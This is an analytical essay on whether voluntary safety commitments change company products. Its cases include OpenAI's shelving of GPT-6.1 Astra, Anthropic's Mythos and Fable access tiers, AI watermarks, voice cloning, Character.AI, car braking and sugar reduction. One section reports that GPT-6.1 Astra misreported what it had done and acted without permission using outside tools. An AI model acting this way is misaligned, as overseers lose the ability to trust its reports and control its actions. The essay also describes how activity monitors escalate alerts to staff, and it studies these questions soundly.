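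OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

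After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in September, but reaching the threshold meant that the release required stronger safeguards.

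OpenAI had planned to add the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

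The problems were in alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described them to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than an older model at staying within its authorised scope, so the new model did worse where the company had just claimed progress. GPT-6.1 Astra was still better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

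These faults don't correspond to any of the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks with thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next release, lists those as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In August, the company had announced that it would go beyond its existing framework and demand stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It therefore shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under a standard that was about six weeks old and still in development. On the day the news broke, it published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

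OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because an assistant that misreports its work or uses services without permission is a worse product for customers. The company might have made the same decision without any public promise, so this case is weaker evidence than Anthropic's classifiers that commitments influence what companies do. It does show that safety staff can stop the release of a nearly finished model that is more capable than the one on sale.

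GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Its safety report has a section on "blocker deception", apparently a test of whether the model stays honest when something prevents it from finishing a task. The day before publishing that report, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) were starting to assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

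OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, sets out different protections for development, internal use and release. Researchers keep models in isolated environments during development, then test their alignment and monitor them closely while employees use them. OpenAI adds protections against public misuse at release. In August, it had said that meeting stricter security standards in its research environments was very costly and delayed its frontier research. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much safer GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved, because they never had access to the earlier model.

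### When tests can't settle the question

Companies often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its main example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because a person making a weapon also needs practical skill, and many attempts fail at some difficult step that a written test doesn't reproduce.

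A better test would measure whether access to a model helps people do real laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned a model's ability to automate AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

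Anthropic defends its use of judgment by arguing that nobody yet knows enough to write precise rules. Its current policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of specifying tests in advance. The company has also found that rigid rules can make testing worse. Its first policy required tests every three months, and in 2024 it finished a round three days late because staff were improving their methods. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Judgment can also make the company more cautious. If it had waited for proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, it would have launched the model without the classifiers.

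Critics reply that a company can use the same freedom to make its promises easier to keep. On the day Opus 4 came out, the essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that such policies were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI. About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been sensible, but the company made it shortly before it had to meet the standard.

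Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. In its current policy, the company acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate. It moved some way towards this in April 2026, when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. OpenAI's embedded assessors also give outsiders a closer look at the evidence, but the companies still make the release decisions.

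Companies are probably more willing to act on an uncertain test result when they can still release the model. Anthropic with Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra both took seriously the possibility that the model had reached a threshold before they had proof, and both could then add safeguards and launch. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. Higher levels might require protection against the most capable state hackers, which, according to Anthropic, the research organisation RAND considers impossible at present. A company that treated an uncertain result as a reason for that level of security would have to hold the model back indefinitely. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in such a situation in 2026, before the situation had arisen.

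## Which product decisions commitments can change

Holding a model back indefinitely would cost a company more than almost anything else in its safety commitments. Most product decisions are smaller: what to build, what to train it on, which safeguards to add, when to launch, who may use it, whether to publish the weights, what defaults to set, and whether to withdraw the product. Commitments have affected some of these decisions, but lawsuits, laws and commercial interest explain others better.

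### What to build

In June 2020, during protests over the police murder of George Floyd, three large technology companies restricted their facial recognition software within four days. EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020) reports that IBM said on the Monday it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. On the Wednesday, Amazon barred police from using its software for a year and urged Congress to regulate the technology. On the Thursday, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020).

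The companies made these promises separately, and only IBM's took a product off the market. Amazon and Microsoft kept the technology but refused to sell it to police. IBM gave up little, since its facial recognition business was already minimal, according to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*, and the company still seemed to be supplying police with software that predicts crime.

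Amazon's ban lasted longer than the company had promised. Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules, Computer Weekly reported. Congress didn't pass any, and Amazon extended the ban indefinitely shortly before the year ended, according to Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group.

Google came closer to rejecting a product before building it. It had urged caution about facial recognition since the end of 2018, and its cloud business chose not to sell a general-purpose version. But that decision covered only sales, so Google could keep developing the technology for its own use.

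The companies had no joint commitment on facial recognition, so their own policies, adopted under heavy political pressure, best explain what they did. The case shows that a company will give up a small line of business over a safety or civil rights concern, but it is little evidence of what a company would do if the business were large.

### What to train on

The joint commitments barely touch training data. None of the eight White House promises of 2023 concerns the material that goes into a model.

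The closest documented case is OpenAI's choice of voices. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* describes how the company picked the voices for ChatGPT's voice mode with help from professional actors, talent agencies and casting directors. For a separate speech product in November 2023, actors recorded a 15-second sample for each of six preset voices. These samples determine who the product sounds like, but they are presumably a tiny part of the audio used to train the model.

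OpenAI began selecting voice actors in May 2023, two months before it signed the White House commitments, so the commitments can't have been the reason. The reason was more likely commercial, since hiring actors avoids the risk of a dispute over selling a recognisable person's voice without permission.

### Watermarks on images

Outsiders can check the 2023 promise on AI-generated sound and images more easily than most other promises. A company can put a visible label on an image or add a mark that only software can read, such as metadata (information stored alongside the picture in its file) or an invisible watermark (a subtle pattern in the picture itself). Metadata is easy to remove, and social media platforms often strip it automatically.

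Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, usually including a deepfake of Donald Trump, then searched the files for marks and read each provider's documentation. They found machine-readable marks in images from 19 systems. Twelve used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks, with Google's Gemini using both. The researchers may have missed some marks that the companies kept secret.

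Five of the 50 systems came from companies that had signed the 2023 commitments: ChatGPT, Gemini, Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. All five marked their images, compared with 14 of the other 45. But most of those 45 were apps or small projects that relied on someone else's model. Among companies that ran their own model in their own product, all four signatories marked their images and so did four of the six non-signatories, including Midjourney and Runway. Signing may have made some difference, but there are too few companies to tell.

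Large companies have other reasons to mark images. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that many of them also run search engines or social platforms, which they don't want filled with AI-generated images. Models also tend to get worse when they train on AI-generated material, so developers benefit from being able to recognise and exclude it.

Visible labels were much rarer, so companies mostly kept the promise in a form that customers don't notice. Only nine of the 50 systems added a visible label, and users could avoid five of those, for example by ticking a box or paying. The researchers attribute their rarity to the labels' effect on users' experience, not to cost or technical difficulty.

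A machine-readable mark helps ordinary users only if the platform where they see the image reads the mark and shows a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts, or about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, although both had spoken publicly about helping people recognise it.

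When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts and Instagram labelled 14% (15 of 105). Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator that the results confirmed that these companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That slightly overstates the problem, since the companies had done some of what they promised. But the improvement came after a public audit and shortly before new laws, so the commitments alone may not explain it.

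Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that a commitment can lead a firm to add a safeguard, because the company's own policy required such protection before launch.

### When to release voice cloning

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. The model can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, which is useful for patients who have lost the ability to speak but also for fraud. OpenAI first used it for preset voices, then began testing custom voices privately with a few partners in late 2023.

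In March 2024, OpenAI announced that it would preview its synthetic voice technology but not release it widely. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) says the decision was "in line with our approach to AI safety and our voluntary commitments". Companies rarely link a particular release decision to their commitments so directly.

OpenAI required its partners to get explicit consent from anyone whose voice they copied and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. It watermarked the audio and monitored its use. It also said any broad release should include a way to check that speakers had consented and a list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

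The signatories to the White House commitments promised to mark synthetic audio, which helps explain the watermark, but nothing in the text required them to hold back a voice-cloning product. OpenAI had its own reasons to wait, including an election year in which a cloned politician's voice could have badly harmed the public and the company's reputation. OpenAI's own policy is therefore the best explanation for the delay, with the joint commitment as a secondary factor.

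The restriction was still in place in October 2026. OpenAI had announced broader access to custom voices in December 2025, but only for eligible customers, "to ensure safe use of this technology" (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*), and the same limit still applied to copying a real voice ten months later. According to OpenAI's instructions for developers, a customer must upload two recordings of the same person. One supplies the voice, and in the other the speaker reads a fixed sentence consenting to the copy. The request fails if the speaker departs from the script.

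Competitors have been less strict. According to xAI's documentation, customers can clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes in its online console, though only enterprise customers can do so through its API. OpenAI has kept its tighter rule anyway, perhaps because cloned voices matter much less to its business than ChatGPT does.

OpenAI restricts who can make custom voices from recordings, but it also sells a less dangerous alternative to the customers it turns away. Any developer can now type a description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", and receive a matching synthetic voice. This requires no recording or consent, and OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person.

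The delay to voice cloning is a clearer case than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the product worked and people wanted it.

### Who gets access to Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at breaking into software. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company at first considered it too dangerous to release. On 9 June, Anthropic launched two successors, Claude Mythos 5 for selected users and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. *Behold Mythos!* explains that they are the same model, except that Fable limits what users can do.

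Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. When Fable's safeguards flag a question about hacking, most Claude applications pass it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Flagged biology questions go to Claude Opus 5. The user still gets a reply, but not from the model whose abilities worry the company. Security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work is affected can apply to verification programmes, and those who pass can use more of the model's abilities.

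Ordinary users seem to lose little from Fable's safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. For hacking and protein design, where the restrictions should matter most, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score. However, after the June launch, Anthropic had to revise Fable 5's biology safeguards because they flagged too many harmless requests.

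No joint commitment calls for two versions of a model. Anthropic's own safety policy probably best explains its decision to offer two versions, since the policy sets stronger protections for models with stronger abilities. The decision is also consistent with the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model with intolerable risks.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to offer two versions of the model, since together they let it sell to nearly everyone. It would lose the security firms if it sold only a locked-down model, and would run a much greater risk of helping an attacker if it sold only an unrestricted one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company went from saying that no existing safeguards were good enough to a public launch in less than three months. Its engineers may have solved the problem quickly, or the company may have become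 more willing to accept the remaining risk; the public evidence fits both explanations.

Anthropic has already relaxed one of Fable's safeguards to meet customers' needs. It keeps users' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, but some businesses don't let suppliers keep their data at all. Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor for misuse inside the customer's own storage. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without the 30-day retention requirement.

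### Whether to publish the weights

Anthropic can separate Fable from Mythos only because it keeps the weights. Anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the safeguards.

After an open image model is published, whoever runs it can leave out the developer's watermark, and most operators did in the systems that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested. The researchers examined ten image generators on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the ten used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, two leading suppliers of open image models. Both companies include an invisible watermark in some of their models, but the researchers found any machine-readable mark in only two of the ten systems.

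Stability AI had signed the White House commitments, but the promise to protect unreleased weights doesn't require a company to keep any model unreleased. A company can publish its weights, lose control of its watermark and still keep that promise. The commitments leave the decision to publish up to the company, so commercial strategy probably explains it. Free models also put pressure on companies that sell access to closed ones.

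### Text watermarks as a default

The 2023 promise to mark AI-generated content covered sound and images but not text. OpenAI had nevertheless built a text watermark, which slightly alters how a model chooses its words and leaves a pattern that software can detect but readers can't see. *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, reported that the tool had been ready for about a year by August 2024. One person familiar with the project said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

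OpenAI gave technical reasons for waiting. The watermark was highly accurate and survived some paraphrasing, but a user could defeat it by running the text through a translation system. OpenAI had also surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't, according to the *Journal*'s report (quoted in Willison, 2024). Willison, a software developer, concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage.

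The survey gives a rough idea of s, the sales a company loses when it keeps a rule and its rival doesn't. People who say they will use a product less may not do so, and few of them would leave altogether. But enough people said they would use the product less to worry a company whose watermark was voluntary and easy to get around.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make AI-generated text, images, sound and video detectable by machine, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers had until 2 December to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

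OpenAI began watermarking text from ChatGPT and Codex in October, but only for users in the EU. According to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026), business customers who use its models through the programming interface can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes the change as a response to the AI Act. OpenAI sells the same product in Europe and America, but turns the watermark on by default only where the law requires it.

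Anthropic watermarks text from its newer models worldwide. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives two reasons, transparency and the need to "comply with our legal obligations". Some users objected, and Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* quotes a software engineer outside the EU who cancelled a subscription over it. EU law didn't require Anthropic to watermark text outside Europe, where it accepted losing some customers, so its own policy explains part of the change. But it had released no such watermark before the law arrived.

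A legal duty doesn't guarantee a working product either. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the European rules. It applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, and state authorities can seek significant civil penalties, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These companies must offer the public a tool that detects their own output. Soon afterwards, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found no dedicated public detector at seven of 13 large providers. Only one company's detector recognised every test image from its own generator.

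### Withdrawing chat for minors

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to invented characters, and many of its users have been teenagers. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III sued the company. Setzer, who was 14, had died by suicide after forming sexual relationships with the app's chatbots. On the day of the lawsuit, the company announced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

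A year later, on 29 October 2025, the company went much further and said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, limiting them to two hours a day until then. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company had by then faced several lawsuits alleging that it endangered children. Lawmakers were also pressing it to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as in effect from 25 November.

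Open-ended chat was the app's main feature, so the ban was a bigger product change than anything in the facial recognition or watermarking cases. Character.AI had not signed the White House commitments, which contained nothing about companionship for children. Lawsuits, along with the prospect of new laws, best explain the ban. The dates support this, since the company changed its product on the day of the first suit and again after several more.

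Character.AI still planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with its characters, K-12 Dive reports, and to check users' ages to keep minors out of the chat. It also promised to fund an independent non-profit laboratory for safety research. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, hoped that banning minors from chat "raises the bar for everybody else", but rivals that want those teenagers as customers have no obligation to do the same.

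### Where promises made a difference

| Decision | Case | What changed | Likely cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | Facial recognition, 2020 | IBM dropped its general product; Amazon and Microsoft refused police | Own policies, under political pressure | Strong on the change; weak as a test, since IBM gave up little |
| What to train on | Actors' voices at OpenAI, 2023 | The company hired the people whose voices it copied | Commercial interest | Weak |
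| Which safeguards to add | Marks on AI-generated images | All five systems from 2023 signatories marked images | Commercial interest, with some help from the joint commitment | Moderate |
| When to release | OpenAI's Voice Engine | Only selected customers can copy a real voice | Own policy; the company also cited its commitments | Moderate to strong |
| Who gets access | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | The public gets a version with limits on hacking and biology | Own policy and commercial interest | Strong on the change, moderate on the cause |
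| Whether to publish weights | Stability AI's image models | The commitments did not rule out publication | Commercial interest | Weak |
| Which defaults to ship | Text watermarks in ChatGPT | On by default in the EU only | Law | Strong |
| When to withdraw a product | Character.AI, 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits | Strong |

The cases partly support the idea that commitments change safeguards, access and timing more easily than the choice of what to build. OpenAI built Voice Engine and Anthropic built Mythos before deciding how to restrict them. A company that has already paid to develop a model can add a filter or choose its customers and still earn money from it. If a company decides not to build a model, it earns nothing from it, and a rival may build it instead.

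Commitments tend to lead firms to add safeguards rather than drop products, but there are exceptions. OpenAI had finished building a text watermark, a safeguard, but didn't release it until a law required it. Companies also rarely use visible labels on images, which are another safeguard. IBM's promise to leave facial recognition ended a whole product.

The number of customers at stake explains these exceptions better than the type of decision does. Invisible marks on images lost companies almost no sales, and large companies widely adopted them. OpenAI feared that text watermarks would drive users to rivals. IBM had few facial recognition customers to lose. In the two-company game, a promise holds without a penalty when s is small, and s seems small in most of the voluntary changes here. Character.AI gave up something far more important to its business, but did so under legal pressure.

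This explanation also has a weakness, because outsiders can see a filter on a released product but usually don't learn about products that a company decided not to build. If a laboratory dropped a plan for an especially dangerous biology model because it couldn't meet its own safety policy, it might never tell anyone. Commitments could therefore influence early decisions more than the public cases suggest, although a company that dropped a product for safety reasons would have a good reason to publicize it.

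None of the eight cases shows a joint commitment changing a product on its own. The White House text comes closest, with marks on images and the watermark on Voice Engine's audio. These are among the few measures it describes in enough detail for an engineer to build.

### Safety work that companies can sell

Firms have turned some restrictions into products. Anthropic's verification programmes let vetted security teams and biologists use capabilities that other customers can't. OpenAI's consent procedure similarly lets a business get its own brand voice without OpenAI opening voice cloning to fraudsters.

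Watermarks have spread between competitors in a similar way. Google developed SynthID, an invisible watermark, for its own models. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies Google has worked with on the technology. Anthropic's text watermark is also a version of SynthID. OpenAI, which puts SynthID in its images and audio, now offers developers a service that checks files for the marks, according to its *Advancing content provenance*. Other firms, such as Pangram, sell detection on its own. The newsletter platform Substack has built in Pangram's software for spotting AI-generated text.

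A company that earns money from a safeguard will probably keep it whether or not it has promised to. But a company can also make money by charging customers to remove a safeguard. Several of the smaller image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested put a visible label on pictures from free accounts and removed it for paying customers.

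## Agreements that changed products in cars, food and film

It is hard to tell how much any AI commitment has changed a product, because companies publish few figures that outsiders can compare from year to year. Older industries offer better evidence. Carmakers and food companies made promises about things that researchers could count, such as brakes and grams of sugar, and from 1934 Hollywood's studios sent their films to a single office for approval.

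### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or other sensors to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make it standard on nearly all new cars and light trucks by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and SUVs by September 2025. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

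Under the terms that IIHS (2016) published, a system had to warn the driver and cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two track tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Each company supplied its own yearly figures, which went into a public file with its letter of commitment. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, helped to monitor progress.

NHTSA estimated that the carmakers' pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than regulation could. Critics thought the terms were too lenient. Lowy (2016), in *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022*, quotes Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, who said the long lead time was "all about the auto companies saving money", since it spared them from redesigning cars early. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety said the performance standard was so low that it would save few if any lives.

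NHTSA and IIHS published the first count of vehicles with automatic emergency braking for those built in the year to August 2017. About 30% of the 20 companies' new vehicles had it, according to Insurance Journal (2019), but the share varied widely between companies.

| Carmaker | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Toyota | 56% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Honda | 30% | 93% | 100% |
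| General Motors | 20% | 73% | 98% |
| Stellantis (Fiat Chrysler in 2017) | 6% | 96% | 96% |
| Ford | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 75% | 99% |
| Porsche | 0% | 70% | 96% |

IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that all 20 automakers passed the 95% mark by the deadline. Many did so only near the deadline. Ten had finished by 2020, when five others still equipped less than half of their vehicles with autobrake, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Stellantis went from 43% to over 95% in one year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022).

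Not all of this was due to the pledge. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had nearly finished fitting the brakes by the first count, and NHTSA's and IIHS's safety ratings already rewarded cars that had them. NHTSA's 2024 braking rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, notes that only about 70% of vehicles had two earlier technologies, electronic stability control or rear-visibility systems, while the agency's ratings programme covered them. That gives a rough idea of what ratings achieve without a pledge. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche had each fitted the brakes to between 70% and 75% of their cars a year before the pledge's deadline, then jumped to at least 96%. The pledge probably added most for that last quarter or so of cars, although planned redesigns may explain some of the jump.

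IIHS found that automatic emergency braking halves rear-end crashes, and expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. Carmakers kept improving the systems despite the low minimum standard. Their effectiveness rose from 46% in models from 2015–2017 to 52% in those from 2021–2023, according to MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*.

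But the companies made the least progress where the target was less strict. The 2025 target covers each company's whole output, so a company that makes mostly lighter vehicles can reach 95% while fitting the brakes to few of its heavy ones. General Motors had already reached the target in 2023, when only 6% of its heaviest pickups and vans had the brakes.

Ditlow's criticism also proved partly right. NHTSA says the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, which the pledge didn't cover. After Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021, the agency wrote one that requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and cost about $354 million a year.

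The carmakers' trade association and several manufacturers fought the rule by asking NHTSA to reconsider it, and in January 2025 the association went to court (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to 2031. Its tests of 2025 models had found that the brakes performed poorly at high speed and in low light (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). A safety group called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The industry had kept its earlier promise, which existing technology could satisfy, but resisted a rule that it couldn't yet meet.

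### Carbon dioxide from European cars

European carmakers had earlier made a more expensive promise. In 1998 their trade association told the European Commission that its members would cut the average emissions of their new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 level. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach the same average by 2009. The EU published yearly averages, so anyone could track the industry's progress.

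Carmakers made good progress at first, partly because buyers were switching to diesel cars, which burn less fuel per kilometre. Then progress slowed. The average new car sold in the EU in 2008 emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre, which meant emissions had fallen roughly 70% of the way from the 1995 level to the target.

The target applied to each association as a whole, and companies had no individual targets, so a company that sold heavy, powerful cars could free-ride on the others' efforts to bring the average down. Cutting emissions also required expensive engineering or persuading customers to buy smaller cars, at a time when many wanted bigger ones.

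In 2009 the EU replaced carmakers' voluntary promise with a law. It set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2015, gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars, and imposed fines that rose to €95 per car for each gram over the limit. The industry met the 2015 target two years early, but some of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between official tests and real driving grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015.

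### Sugar, by request and by tax

In 2016 the British government asked food companies to cut sugar voluntarily and announced a tax on sugary soft drinks. The voluntary programme set an "ambition" of 20% less sugar by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's intake, such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate. The tax, called the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, took effect in April 2018. It exempts drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml and has a higher rate for those with 8 grams or more.

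UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) gives the results for products sold in shops, weighted by sales.

| Products | Pressure on companies | Period | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods in the programme | Voluntary ambition of −20% | 2015–2020 | −3.5% |
| Soft drinks | Tax on 5 g per 100 ml or more | 2015–2020 | −46% |
| Bottled and packaged milk drinks | Voluntary ambition of −20%; exempt from the tax | 2017–2020 | −29.7% |

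In the first two rows, the tax appears to have worked far better than the voluntary programme. Food Manufacture's *Food industry sugar reduction* (2022) quotes Graham MacGregor, the chairman of the campaign group Action on Sugar, calling the voluntary programme "an abject failure due to a lack of enforcement". Sugar fell even less in restaurants, cafés and takeaways than in shops, by 0.2% from 2017.

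However, a drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener, whereas sugar also gives a biscuit or a chocolate bar its bulk and texture. Results within the voluntary programme varied accordingly. Breakfast cereals lost 14.9% of their sugar and yogurts 13.5%, but chocolate lost only 0.9%.

The milk drinks, which were not taxed, make a fairer comparison with the taxed drinks, and sugar in both fell by between 11% and 12% a year. HMRC and HM Treasury's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy consultation* (2025) calls the milk drinks' 29.7% reduction "considerably less" than the 46% for taxed drinks, but the first figure covers three years and the second covers five.

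This suggests that much of the gap between 3.5% and 46% comes from how hard the products are to change. It doesn't show that promises work as well as taxes, because the makers of milk drinks could see what had happened to soft drinks and had reason to fear that they would be taxed next. The government has since decided to end their exemption in January 2028.

The UK's soft drinks levy was very effective because companies could avoid it by changing their recipes. The government announced it two years ahead, and by 2019 about 65% of the drinks that had contained more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml had fallen below that level. The levy raised £240 million in its first year instead of the forecast £520 million, according to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025). The Institute for Fiscal Studies attributes nearly 80% of the resulting fall in sugar intake to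 new recipes and the rest to customers switching drinks.

Companies often cut sugar to just below the threshold and no further. IFS found that drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar rose from 2% of the volume sold before the levy to 10% afterwards. The government will therefore lower the threshold to 4.5 grams in 2028. IFS expects that change and the tax on milk drinks together to cut an average of 0.3 calories per person per day, compared with 18 for the original levy.

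People don't always eat less sugar when foods contain less of it. The total amount of sugar sold in the programme's foods rose by 7.1% between 2015 and 2020, partly because people ate at home more during the pandemic. The total sugar sold in taxed drinks fell by 39.8%, even though sales of the drinks grew, according to Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction*.

According to Action on Sugar's *UK Sugar Reduction Programme*, the government had said it would consider other measures if the voluntary programme fell short. It still has no plan to tax sugary food, but it intends to make large food companies report their sales of healthier food.

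### Salt before and after 2011

During the 2000s Britain's Food Standards Agency, a government body, set salt targets for dozens of kinds of food and pressed companies to meet them. Supervision loosened in 2011, when a new government moved the salt programme into its Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies chose which pledges to sign and reported on their own progress.

In *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019) used urine samples from people in England to compare trends in salt intake before and after the Deal began in 2011. From 2003 to 2010, men's average daily intake fell by 0.20 grams each year and women's by 0.12. After 2011, the yearly falls shrank to 0.11 and 0.07 grams. The researchers projected about 26,000 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer from 2019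 to 2025 if the Deal continued unchanged.

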